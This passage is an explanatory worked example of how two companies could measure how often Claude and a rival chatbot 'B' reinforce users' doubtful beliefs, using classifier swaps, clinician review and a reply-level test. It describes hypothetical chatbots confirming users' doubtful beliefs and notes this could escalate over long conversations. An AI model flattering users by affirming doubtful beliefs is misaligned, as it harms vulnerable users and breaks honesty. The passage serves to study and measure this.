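If the procedures match, the companies can exchange labellers. Each runs both classifiers on 500,000 of its own conversations and shares only the totals.

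| Conversations | Claude study's classifier | B's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 from Claude | 380 flags (0.076%) | 600 flags (0.120%) |
| 500,000 from B | 625 flags (0.125%) | 1,000 flags (0.200%) |

If labelling were the only cause of the gap, each classifier would give the same rate on both services. If the users or chatbots were the only cause, both classifiers would give 0.076% on Claude and 0.20% on B. In this example, both matter. B's classifier flags about 1.6 times as many conversations as the other classifier on either service, and both classifiers flag B's conversations about 1.65 times as often as Claude's. Multiplying these two ratios gives the original gap of 2.6.

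The totals don't show which classifier is right, so the companies need to exchange labelled samples of conversations from users who have given permission. The same clinicians read 200 flagged conversations from each of the four groups, without knowing which service or classifier they came from.

| Conversations | Classifier | Flags | Confirmed by clinicians | Estimated true cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
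| Claude | Claude study's | 380 | 70% | 266 | 0.053% |
| Claude | B's | 600 | 45% | 270 | 0.054% |
| B | Claude study's | 625 | 75% | 469 | 0.094% |
| B | B's | 1,000 | 47% | 470 | 0.094% |

B's classifier finds about as many cases as the other one but adds a lot of false alarms. With the false alarms removed, B's rate is about 1.75 times Claude's instead of 2.6 times. Each confirmed share has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 percentage points, so the 1.75 is approximate. The clinicians also need to read some unflagged conversations, because both classifiers may miss more cases on one service than on the other.

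The remaining difference could come from the users or from the chatbots. Standardising by topic removes only part of the difference between users. To test the chatbots directly, researchers can take 2,000 conversations up to a message in which the user asks for confirmation of a doubtful belief, and have both chatbots write the next reply. If Claude confirms the belief 80 times and B's chatbot does so 120 times, B's chatbot is 1.5 times as likely to confirm it, which would account for most of the 1.75-fold difference.

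This last division is rough because a single reply doesn't show how a whole conversation would go. A user who is told "you're right" may return with a larger claim, while one who meets some disagreement may change the subject or leave. A small difference between two chatbots' replies could therefore grow over fifty exchanges. Measuring that effect would take a randomised trial with real users.
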